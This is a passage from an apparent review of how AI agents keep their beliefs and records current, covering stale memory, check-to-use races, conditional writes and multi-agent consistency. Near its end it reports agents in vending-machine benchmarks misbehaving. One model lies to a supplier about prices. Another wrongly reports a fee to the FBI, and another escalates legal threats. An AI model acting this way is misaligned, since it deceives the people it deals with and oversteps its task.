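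The evidence for following dependencies is weaker. Without it, PACMI failed to mark any of the affected downstream notes, and its errors rose from 3 to 11, though the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old notes, and the model received up to five entries for each question. These almost always included the new evidence, so the model could often answer correctly even when the notes' states were wrong. A larger store might show a clearer benefit. The researchers also supplied the dependencies, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could work them out from its notes.

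PACMI's rule for spreading a change is also cruder than Doyle's. If a note loses one of two independent reasons, PACMI marks it as needing verification, while Doyle's system would keep it. In the shop, PACMI would send the agent to check whether customers can buy water today, even though a colleague had just seen some. This problem could not appear in the benchmark because none of its notes had two independent reasons.

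### Letting a rule choose the newest value

If every statement has a reliable date or number, a simple rule can choose between versions. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this in a paper first titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. They used part of MemoryAgentBench, a set of memory tests, in which numbered statements contradict one another and the highest number is the newest. In their method, GPT-4o-mini lists every retrieved statement that matches the question, and ordinary code then picks the one with the highest number. They compared this with two alternatives, using the same search results:

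| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the longest text |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists the matches, then a model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists the matches, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

The original title overstates the role of the code, which added only two points on average and nothing with the longest text. Most of the improvement came from listing the matches before choosing. Direct answering also used a more random sampling setting, which may explain part of the difference. The method showed no advantage on 45 questions from another benchmark, LongMemEval, where it got 26 right and direct answering got 29.

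A system can choose the right version and still fail a question on this kind of test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a program that applies MemoryAgentBench's rule exactly, and it answered 80.25% of the conflict questions correctly. For 67 of the questions it missed, the official answer relied on a statement that a newer one had replaced, so a system that follows the rule will be marked wrong. For example, the statements first give New Delhi as India's capital and then Grosseto, but the official answer is New Delhi.

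Reddy and Challaram's method chooses an answer but leaves the older statements in the store, along with any conclusions the agent drew from them. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) likewise treats their result as an improvement in how a system assembles what it recalls, rather than in how it edits its memory.

The rule also works only if the newest statement is right. If the agent correctly reads 40 on a display at 9:00 and misreads it as 14 at 9:01, the rule selects the error. *LatticeMind* (2026) describes a system that first compares the strength of the evidence, then uses dates to break ties, and asks a language model only if neither resolves the conflict. Some conflicts can't be resolved from what is in the store. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on such cases, including whether they ask the user a question that would resolve the conflict.

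### Checking the answer before it goes out

An agent can correct its notes and still act on the old belief. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when open models answered with an outdated value, researchers could often still recover the new one from the models' internal activity. The models had processed the change but had not used it in their answers.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, therefore check the draft answer. In their example, a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, and the assistant drafts weekend ideas that suit Seattle. A checker that looks for false claims may pass the draft because it never states where the user lives. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the outdated belief in 88% of answers to direct questions about the change, but only 38% of answers to open-ended requests.

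Their system works in the opposite direction, starting from a list of what has changed in the user's life and checking whether the draft fits each new value. A language model proposes each change and supports it with two quotations from stored memory. Ordinary code then confirms that the quotations are real and that the second is newer. If the draft relies on the old value, a model rewrites the draft.

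On *STALE*, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the overall score was 39.5% for the drafts alone, 68.6% with an earlier version of the audit and 73.6% with the full system. On the questions that required applying a change without a prompt, the average rose from 56% to 66% and then to 78%. A version with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, scored 69.2% overall, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. These scores aren't directly comparable with CUPMEM's because the underlying models differ.

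The code that checks the quotations can't tell whether the newer quotation replaces the older one. In a separate test, it rejected all 900 proposals with faults such as reversed dates or missing quotations, but accepted all 290 in which the older statement was still valid. Turning the check off made almost no difference to accuracy, because the model rarely proposed a false change. A weaker model might propose more.

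### Withdrawing too much or too little

A memory system can also withdraw beliefs that are still true. In Sun and He's tests, the earlier version of their audit caught 97.5% of real changes but wrongly flagged valid beliefs in 5% to 58% of cases, depending on the type. The full system caught fewer real changes (87.5%) but repaired only 7 of the 237 answers that needed no repair (about 3%).

Even this low rate matters when changes are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers involve a real change, the system will catch about 44 of them and make about 28 unnecessary repairs, so nearly two in five repairs will be mistaken. The full system also rewrote about 80% of the answers that involved no conflict, mostly by asking the user to confirm something. A version that made only repairs rewrote 3% of them and scored 72.3% on *STALE*, compared with 73.6% for the full system. Sun and He recommend the repair-only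 version wherever unnecessary questions would be a problem. The checker's quality also matters. When GPT-4o-mini did the checking, accuracy on a set of ordinary questions fell from 60.0% to 43.3%.

If the agent hasn't recorded a dependency, it may keep a belief it should withdraw. Doyle's program could record each inference as the problem solver made it, but a language model infers much of what it writes without listing its reasons. A list it produces afterwards may leave some out, especially assumptions that seem too obvious to write down.

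*A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (Cignarale and Kuznets, 2023) gives an example in which two players each receive a natural number and know that the two numbers are consecutive. The first player has 1, the second has 2, and the first announces that he knows the second's number. This seems impossible to the second player, because a player with 1 shouldn't be able to tell whether the other number is 0 or 2, and a player with 3 shouldn't be able to tell whether it is 2 or 4. But the first player learned at school that the natural numbers start at 1. The second player has to withdraw her assumption that they share a definition of the natural numbers, an assumption that isn't in the rules of the game. She can then work out that the first player has 1.

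A third problem is that rewriting notes in place erases their earlier values. Wang and colleagues tested a system in which a language model rewrote old notes whenever new evidence arrived. The system identified every note that the evidence directly replaced, but it answered only 42 of 100 questions about the past correctly because the earlier values were gone. Wang and colleagues link this to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), which reports that memories degrade as models keep revising them.

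*MoM* (2026) points out that if a system overwrites a note by mistake, it can't recover the original from its memory. Several recent designs therefore keep the old note but take it out of use. *MindMemOS* (2026) moves it to an archive with a link from the note that replaced it, and *MEMOIR* (2026) can restore any note it retires. *MEMOIR* also leaves the notes unchanged whenever the model's verdict is unclear or the program can't read it. This prevents an unusable verdict from removing sound beliefs, but it also leaves some stale ones in use.

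## The interval between checking and acting

Suppose the shop agent has corrected its notes and reads from the stock database that five bottles are left. A customer wants three. While the agent spends ten seconds working out its reply, someone at the till buys all five. The agent then confirms the order, relying on a belief that was true when it read the database but has since become false.

The check-to-use gap is the time between reading a state and acting on it. Scheduled refreshing can't close it, because the gap begins after the latest reading. In ordinary software the gap often lasts milliseconds, but a language model takes seconds or minutes to reason and produce its next action. If a web page changes at random once a minute on average, the chance that it changes during a ten-second gap is 1 − exp(−10/60), or about 15%.

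### When the same click reaches a different target

Operating systems have long had this problem with files. A program checks that a file is safe, and by the time it opens the file, the same name may refer to a different one. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied it in agents that use a web browser. If the page is in state s₁ when the agent reads it and s₂ when the agent carries out action a, the agent is exposed when

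s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The second part matters most because many page changes leave the target unchanged.

The main example is the Forbes homepage. After the page appears, an advertisement loads over an article while the agent is deciding to click on it, so the click opens the advertiser's page. A person would usually notice the advertisement and avoid it.

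The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. The cases covered three kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up appears where the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy it for at most $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

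The three agents that withstood layout changes click on a named element of the page, while the others click on a screen position. If the named element moves, the click follows it, and if it disappears, the click usually fails harmlessly. Naming the element doesn't help with the ticket, because only the price has changed and the click still reaches the "buy" button.

The results show that agents don't notice when the built pages change, but those changes follow a fixed schedule, so the results don't measure how often such changes cause trouble in everyday browsing. Some of the real-website cases are also strict. In two of them, the agent has to report the current price of a share or of bitcoin, and it fails if the price has changed by the time it answers.

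### Checking the page just before acting

Jiang and colleagues propose pre-execution validation as a defence. When the agent reads the page, a program starts recording changes to its elements, text and layout. Just before the agent acts, the program checks this record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program cancels it and alerts the user.

They added this defence to one agent, a sample application from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. They then ran each case ten times. With validation, the agent never acted on an outdated page. A warning in the prompt about page changes made no measurable difference, much like the reminders about elapsed time that Cheng and colleagues tried. Validation added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning.

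About 0.13 seconds remain between the check and the action. For a page that changes once a minute, this shorter gap lowers the chance of an unnoticed change from 15% to 0.2%. In a stress test that timed page changes to fall close to the action, the agent still failed in two or three of every 1,000 trials.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the page changed in every case and the program cancels an action after any change it records. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can cause unnecessary interruptions, but did not measure how often this happens or how many tasks the agent could still finish. If a price on the page changes at random every three seconds on average, only 4% of ten-second gaps will pass without a change, so the agent would rarely act. The program also monitors only the page, so the check passes if the shop has raised its price but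 the page hasn't refreshed.

### Gaps between tool calls

An agent can also read something with one tool and act on it with another. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took 66 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks were vulnerable, meaning that a later tool call relied on something an earlier one had read. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

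| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | A model rewords the request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | A program looks for pairs of tool calls that GPT-4o had labelled as risky | It detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans |
| Fusing tools | Two calls run as one, with no reasoning between them | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

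With all three defences together, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs across 66 tasks. The researchers did not change anything during the gaps, so a "vulnerability" here means that a change could have caused harm.

Fusing tools shortened the gap most, but it works only when the model doesn't need to process the first result before the second call. An agent can fuse looking up a colleague's address with sending a message to it. If the agent has to read an invoice to decide whether to pay it, the model must run between the two calls. Even a fused pair leaves 0.07 seconds in which another program could change the data, unless the system that holds the data prevents it.

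### Writes with a condition attached

The only way to remove the gap is to make the check and the action one indivisible step. An agent can't do this by itself, but the system that stores the record can. In a conditional write, the agent sends its change together with a condition, and the system makes the change only if the condition holds at that moment. A common condition is that the record still has the version number the agent read.

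Suppose the agent reads the stock record at 9:00 and decides to set aside 20 bottles for a customer:

| Step | Shop agent | Till | Stock record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the record | | 40 bottles, version 7 |
| 2 | Works out its reply | Saves a sale of 35 | 5 bottles, version 8 |
| 3 | Asks to save "20 left", if the version is still 7 | | 5 bottles, version 8 |
| 4 | Gets a refusal and reads the record again | | 5 bottles, version 8 |

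Without the condition, the database would have saved "20 left" in step 3 and erased the till's sale. After the refusal, the agent has to reconsider the order, because if it sends the same write again with version 8, the database will accept it and erase the sale anyway.

A version check also rejects writes after harmless changes. If the till had sold two bottles instead of 35, the agent could still have set aside 20, but the check would have rejected the write because the version had changed. The agent could avoid this by telling the database to subtract 20 only if at least 20 remain.

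Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these approaches in the PostgreSQL database. They used 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, and had another program make a harmful or harmless change just before the write took effect:

| What the system checks | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
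| Nothing | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| The relevant facts, in a separate step just before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| That nothing in the database has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| That the record's version is the same | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| The relevant facts, as part of the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

A separate check looks useless here because the test forced every change into the gap between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random moments, the separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while writes with no check were unsafe in 66% of attempts in one busy setting. A late check is therefore a reasonable defence when the system doesn't support conditional writes. The version check's 80% also reflects the test's design, in which four out of five harmless changes altered the record's version.

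Checking only the relevant facts is safe only if the designer has listed all of them. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and the fact-based check let all five through. The version check stopped the three that altered the record but missed the two that changed something stored elsewhere. A designer who isn't sure which facts matter may therefore prefer the version check and accept some unnecessary refusals.

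The version number should come from the software that read the record. When Zheng and colleagues let three small models supply it, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe writes. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. When the software supplied the number, there were no unsafe writes.

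The wording of a refusal also affects what the agent does next. In cases where no retry was safe, four small models retried 48.2% of the time when told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the record. With the current record attached instead, the rate fell to 26.6%. It was 5.2% when the models were told that a requirement had failed, and 1.6% when they were told which requirement had failed and the current value. The shop's database should therefore return "refused: 20 bottles requested, 5 in stock" instead of "version conflict".

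### Several agents and one set of records

When two agents read the same note, add a line each and save the whole note, the second save erases the first agent's line, an error called a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry and the system kept only the last write. Agents silently overwrote one another's work in all 20 trials. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. A version check prevents this error by refusing the second save, so that the second agent can add its line to the updated note.

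Agents can also break a rule without overwriting anything. Suppose the shop has two freezers and a rule that at least one must stay on. Two maintenance agents each see that both are running. One switches off the left freezer for cleaning, on condition that the left freezer's record hasn't changed, and the other does the same with the right. Both conditions hold, so both freezers end up off. The two bank withdrawals described earlier fail in the same way. One solution is a shared count of running freezers. Before switching a freezer off, each agent must subtract one from the count, which the system allows only if the count is at least two. The system therefore refuses the second agent.

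*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that run programs under common management. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Another had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the software version before the first had repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy had the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the correct version.

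Checking the whole rule as part of the write may not be enough either. Zheng and colleagues tested a rule that an agent may delete a file only if no job refers to it. When another program was in the middle of adding a reference, the database checked the rule against a snapshot taken before the reference was saved, and all 100 deletions in the test were unsafe. Requiring both programs to lock the file's record first prevented all the unsafe deletions.

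Locks cause long waits when the program holding them is a language model. If an agent locks the stock record and then thinks for three minutes, the till has to wait. *Atomix* (2026) points out that locking each tool call separately avoids the wait but leaves the planning time between calls unprotected. Lyu and colleagues compared ways of coordinating agents on ten workloads in which the agents often conflicted. Holding locks until each agent finished made the work only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and the agents often deadlocked, each waiting for a lock the other held. Letting them run freely and restarting any agent if the data it had read changed was slower than running them in turn, and used 1.83 times as many tokens. With no coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded.

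Their own system, CoAgent, puts the agents in a fixed order at the start. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later one, which decides whether the change affects its work and, if so, repairs only the affected part. In the Kubernetes case, the second agent would only have to change the software version of its copy. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn and used 1.15 times as many tokens. However, it relies on the model to recognise which changes matter, and a low-cost model misjudged this in 5% of trials.

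Khan found lower costs. Restarting agents after a conflict added about 8% to token use on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. Locking raised costs by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The overhead of coordination seems to depend heavily on how often the agents conflict and how much work each restart discards.

Researchers have only recently begun to define consistency for memory that agents share. In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* noted that no formal definition existed. It argued that a definition would have to specify when and in what order an agent's writes become visible to others, and how a reader should resolve conflicts between versions. In June, Khan published formal definitions of four errors, with computer-checked proofs that certain designs prevent them. In one, an agent reads a trip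 date of 14 June, the user changes it to 21 June while the model is writing, and the agent books a flight for the 14th. The definitions assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which is usually false in practice.

Correcting a shared note leaves the old value in the context window of any agent that has already read it, so agents' beliefs can still disagree when the store is consistent. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists such stale information and unresolved contradictions among the main failures of shared memory. Agents that read the old value must reread the note, or the software must notify them of the change.

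### A world that keeps moving while the model thinks

The check-to-use gap doesn't show up in many tests of agents. *ARE* (2025), a paper on Meta's testing platform, notes that well-known benchmarks such as SWE-bench pause the environment while the agent works. On Meta's platform, the clock keeps running while the model reasons, and scheduled events happen whether or not the agent is ready.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built on this platform, that simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. People wrote 800 scenarios, and the researchers made 320 more by adding disturbances or replacing apps with other agents. The software passes on notifications just before each call to the model, so if an email arrives while the model is writing its next action, the agent learns of it only after that action.

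The table shows the percentage of scenarios that agents completed successfully. GPT-5 appears at three settings, from the least reasoning to the most:

| Category | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, high | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out many changes | 31.9 | 52.7 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 39.2 |
| Searching | 26.2 | 64.2 | 79.6 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Handling ambiguous requests | 20.6 | 39.6 | 51.9 | 24.2 | 18.1 |
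| Adapting to new events | 19.2 | 30.2 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Acting on time | 5.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Coping with disturbances | 13.1 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 27.7 | 20.4 |
| Working with other agents | 11.5 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 27.9 | 20.4 |
| Overall | 18.2 | 34.6 | 42.1 | 34.8 | 25.8 |

More reasoning helped GPT-5 in most categories but made it worse at acting on time. In one timed task, the agent asks the user's colleagues who will order a taxi, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. To separate slowness from poor judgement, Froger and colleagues repeated the timed tasks without counting the model's response time. GPT-5's score at the high reasoning setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. Both models still failed most of the tasks, so slowness was not the only problem. Some tasks also required several actions at almost the same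 moment, which the test software could not perform.

These scores measure missed deadlines more than stale beliefs. The category closest to the shop agent's problem is adapting to new events, such as a friend's request to move a meeting that the agent has already put in the calendar. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better. The researchers suggest that agents should reason briefly about routine steps and at length only about difficult ones. Reasoning briefly would also shorten the time between checking and acting on routine steps.

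### Actions that cannot be made conditional or undone

A shop can make a write to its own database conditional, but most email systems can't send a message only if five bottles are still in stock. The agent also can't recall the message afterwards. The same is true of many payments and of anything the shop sends out by van.

Some actions that look permanent can be undone if the agent prepares first. In CoAgent, each tool saves whatever it will need to undo its action before acting, so a tool that deletes a database first makes a copy. CoAgent treats external emails and payments as irreversible, so it holds them back until every agent earlier in the order has finished. By then, none of those agents can change what the email or payment relies on, though people and programs outside the system still can. This delay makes the customer wait longer for a reply.

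The shop agent can often avoid the problem by reserving the bottles before promising them to the customer. It has the database set aside three bottles if at least three remain, and emails the customer only after the reservation succeeds. Other customers can't buy those bottles while the agent writes the email, so the check-to-use gap does no harm. If the customer cancels, the agent releases the reservation.

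When the agent deals with someone else's system, it may be able to include the condition in its request. A purchase order with a maximum price lets the supplier's software compare that limit with the current price as it processes the order. If the supplier doesn't support this, the agent can only check as late as possible, and should ask a person first if a mistake would be expensive.

If a payment request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the bank has paid. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a program that checks whether an action has already taken effect before the agent repeats it, and found that this improved reliability without any change to the model. The bank may still be processing the first payment when the agent checks, so a repeated request should carry the same number as the first, as with the missing order described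 earlier.

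## How errors in the world model build up over long tasks

An agent that checks the record just before every payment can still accumulate errors in its world model over a task of several hundred steps. At each step it can misread a figure or miss a change, and later steps rely on the notes from earlier ones, including any mistakes in them.

### What independent errors would predict

In the simplest model, every step has the same probability e of introducing an error, whatever happened before it. The chance of at least one error in H steps is then

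1 − (1 − e)ᴴ

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a 100-step task. Lowering that chance to 10% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

In practice, errors are not independent, because a language model's earlier output is part of its later input. Once the shop agent has a false stock count in its notes, it can reason correctly at every later step that uses the count and still get a wrong result each time.

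One mistake also makes new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models erred more often when their context contained their own earlier errors. They called this self-conditioning, and found that reasoning before answering reduced it. Suppose the error rate per step rises from 1% to 10% after the first mistake. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is still 63%, but the average number of mistakes rises from 1 to 4.3.

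The formula also leaves out recovery. Suppose that at each step a true belief becomes false with probability a, and the agent corrects a false one with probability b. Over a long task, the share of steps at which the belief is false settles at

a / (a + b)

If a true belief becomes false with probability a = 1% per step, an agent that corrects a false belief with probability b = 10% per step is wrong about 9% of the time in the long run. If b is only 1%, the agent is wrong half the time, and if b is zero, it eventually becomes wrong and stays wrong. In this two-state Markov model, each unbroken spell of error lasts 1/b steps on average.

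### Valid actions on a false picture

To find out how errors develop in practice, researchers need to know what an agent takes to be true at each step, as well as whether it finishes the task. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, which appeared in September 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, reconstructed this from logs of agents working on puzzles, customer service, household tasks and research questions. For each benchmark, a fixed program reads the log and extracts the state that the agent's behaviour implies. The state has up to seven parts, including the agent's progress, its beliefs about its surroundings and its next subgoal. A second program builds the true state from sources such as the simulator's records or the official answers. The error is a weighted distance between the two:

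error = √( Σ weight × (difference in that part)² )

The weights add up to 1, and fidelity is 1 minus the error. Song and Cai then compare fidelity with local validity, which is 1 if the agent's action is valid at that point and 0 if it isn't:

local–global gap = local validity − fidelity

A shop agent takes a valid action when it sends a customer a properly written confirmation for 20 bottles. If most of the agent's beliefs about the shop are false, the gap is close to 1.

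The gap between validity and fidelity was largest, at 0.857, when agents drew intermediate conclusions on GAIA, a set of questions that require gathering and combining evidence. Validity can't exceed 1, so average fidelity at those steps was at most 0.143. In simulated airline customer service, the gap was between 0.62 and 0.68. A monitor that only checks whether each action is valid would miss most of these errors.

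The GAIA figure may overstate how much the agents got wrong. Song and Cai built the true state from the official answer, so an agent with no false beliefs that hadn't finished searching might score as badly as a mistaken one.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, agents left incorrect states with probability 0.97, but they also left successful states with probability 0.82. They avoided getting stuck in false beliefs but often lost correct ones.

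### Whether agents collapse like sandpiles

Song and Cai interpret the build-up of errors as self-organized criticality, an idea from physics. The standard example is a sandpile that grows one grain at a time. Without outside adjustment, the pile reaches a slope at which the next grain may move a few others or start a slide across the whole pile. Slide sizes follow a power law, in which doubling the size always divides the frequency by the same factor. Very large slides are therefore much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

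For agents, the counterpart of a slide is an error avalanche, an unbroken run of steps at which the error exceeds a fixed threshold. The avalanche's size is the sum of the errors in the run.

There is good evidence that errors cluster. In simulated retail customer service, large bursts of errors were more common than independent errors with the same average rate would produce. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, fitted the burst sizes better than a pure power law, and so did a power law with a cut-off. The two-state model also explained more of the clustering than independent errors did. In that model, spells of error become exponentially rarer as they get longer, and there is no critical point.

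The largest avalanche in the puzzles grew from 7 to 490 as the tasks got longer. Song and Cai count this as support for their view, but each step adds at most 1 to an avalanche, so a short task cannot produce a large one. Any agent that sometimes fails to recover would show similar growth.

The weakest part of the claim is that agents reach a critical state by themselves. In the puzzles, agents collapsed sharply when the researchers added stress. The amount of stress predicted collapse with a score of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the retail tasks, where stress arose naturally, the score was only 0.616, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well. The paper concludes that the evidence does not support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

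Song and Cai also compared pairs of puzzle runs to see how far a difference between them would spread. The average difference was 0.12 when the chain of dependencies was one link deep and about 1.9 when it was two deep. Chains of four, six and eight links gave almost the same result as two, and the difference stopped growing within about 11 steps. This limit is partly due to the puzzles themselves, since each contains a finite number of facts to get wrong.

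The two-state model is probably more useful to a designer than the sandpile, because it includes how soon the agent corrects itself, which the designer can change. More checking was not always the best way to improve results, though. Agents did best with more exploration or more use of memory in the household tasks, and with either stronger verification or no intervention in the retail tasks.

### Anchoring a simulation to real observations

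Errors also build up when an agent rehearses a task in a simulation, because the simulator's predictions become the input for its next ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained language models to simulate text environments and let agents complete tasks inside them. They checked the results with the kind of replay that Huang and colleagues used. The consistency ratio is the success rate on replay in the real environment divided by the agent's success rate when it works there from the start. The figures below are for one simulator, based on Qwen2.5-7B, and the ratios are averages over seven agents:

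| Environment | Next states predicted exactly | Consistency over whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 67% |

If every inexact prediction made a run fail, and errors were independent, only 18% of five-step runs in TextWorld would succeed. Actual consistency in TextWorld was 92%, partly because a prediction could count as inexact even when it described the right state in different words.

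In WebShop, the simulator predicted more states exactly, but its errors did more damage. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the search results, which are too varied to simulate accurately. A simulator without information about the shop's stock may list a product the shop doesn't sell, and the agent may then spend the rest of the run choosing its size and colour.

With GPT-4o as the agent, consistency in WebShop was 56%. It rose to nearly 100% when the runs began from real search results, so real data at the point where the simulator had the least information removed almost all the drift. GPT-4o completed only 29% of the tasks in the real environment, and consistency of nearly 100% means that replayed runs succeeded at about the same rate.

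Extra checks inside the simulation were less dependable. Li and colleagues had agents simulate a purchase before paying for it. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate in WebShop rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but with up to 50 it rose only to 25.6%. They argue that repeated checks change the text in the agent's context, and therefore its behaviour, which can make the simulation less reliable.

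### Vending machines in 2025

Some of the best-known examples of accumulating error come from a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500, charged it $2 a day, and let it order goods by email and send a second agent to stock the machine. The agent could see the last 30,000 tokens of its history and keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

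The failures usually began when the agent assumed, on the morning of a supplier's expected delivery date, that the goods had already arrived. They could still arrive later that day. When the agent ordered the machine to be stocked, it got an error because the items weren't in the inventory. It only had to wait or look again, but many agents explained the error with another false belief instead.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the system had failed and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before its goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. o3-mini also began one run by assuming that a delivery had arrived. Later,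 it started typing out its tool calls as ordinary text and did nothing effective for about 1,300 messages.

These agents received evidence against their beliefs but explained it away. A closed business should not be paying rent, so the continuing fee contradicted Sonnet's belief that the business had closed, but Sonnet concluded that the fee was the mistake. By then its context window contained several messages in which it had treated the closure as fact. The agents rarely recovered. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash stalled for more than 800 messages before it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then tried again and made some sales.

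Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents failed because their context windows had filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. With nine data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75, so this result is weak evidence. The results for individual models are better evidence. Haiku's sales stopped after 8 days on average, 24 days before its window filled, while Sonnet's continued for 51 days after its window was full. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window. *Memory in the Loop* found that agents failed once the facts they needed exceeded the window, but a vending agent with a missing delivery needed only one fact, which it could look up in the inventory.

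### The same business in 2026

Newer models run the business far better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the test, lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business and deliveries may be late, but agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

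These balances depend heavily on negotiation, so they only indirectly measure how well an agent keeps track of its shop. The pattern of activity is more informative. On average, each model in the 2025 test stopped selling before the simulation ended. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs sees no sign of decline.

Models still have false beliefs, since Andon Labs notes that they misremember prices "all the time". The newer models therefore seem to have become better at preventing a wrong belief from derailing the business than at avoiding wrong beliefs. This is an inference from the two observations, because the benchmark doesn't measure recovery directly.

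Some false statements in these runs were lies, not mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, and 13 steps later told another that it was paying $1.00. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. A program that infers beliefs from an agent's messages could easily record this lie as a false belief about the price.

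### Better records in a real shop

The office shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives some idea of what better records can do outside a simulation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 first ran the shop for about a month and lost money. When someone asked for a new product, the agent tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery time.

In the second phase, the agent's instructions required it to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before it answered. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The agent also received a database of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries, and an inventory list that always showed what the shop had paid for each item, so it could look up figures it might otherwise have misremembered or guessed. It was also given a tool for setting reminders. Weekly losses became rare, and Anthropic counts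 the compulsory procedures among its most effective changes.

It is hard to tell how much the records contributed, because Anthropic also replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, improved the prompts and opened more locations. Its staff also grew tired of pressing the agent for discounts.

Adding a second agent as manager helped less. It ran on the same model and shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, so it was a poor independent check. When the shopkeeper asked to treat a customer leniently, the manager agreed about eight times as often as it refused.

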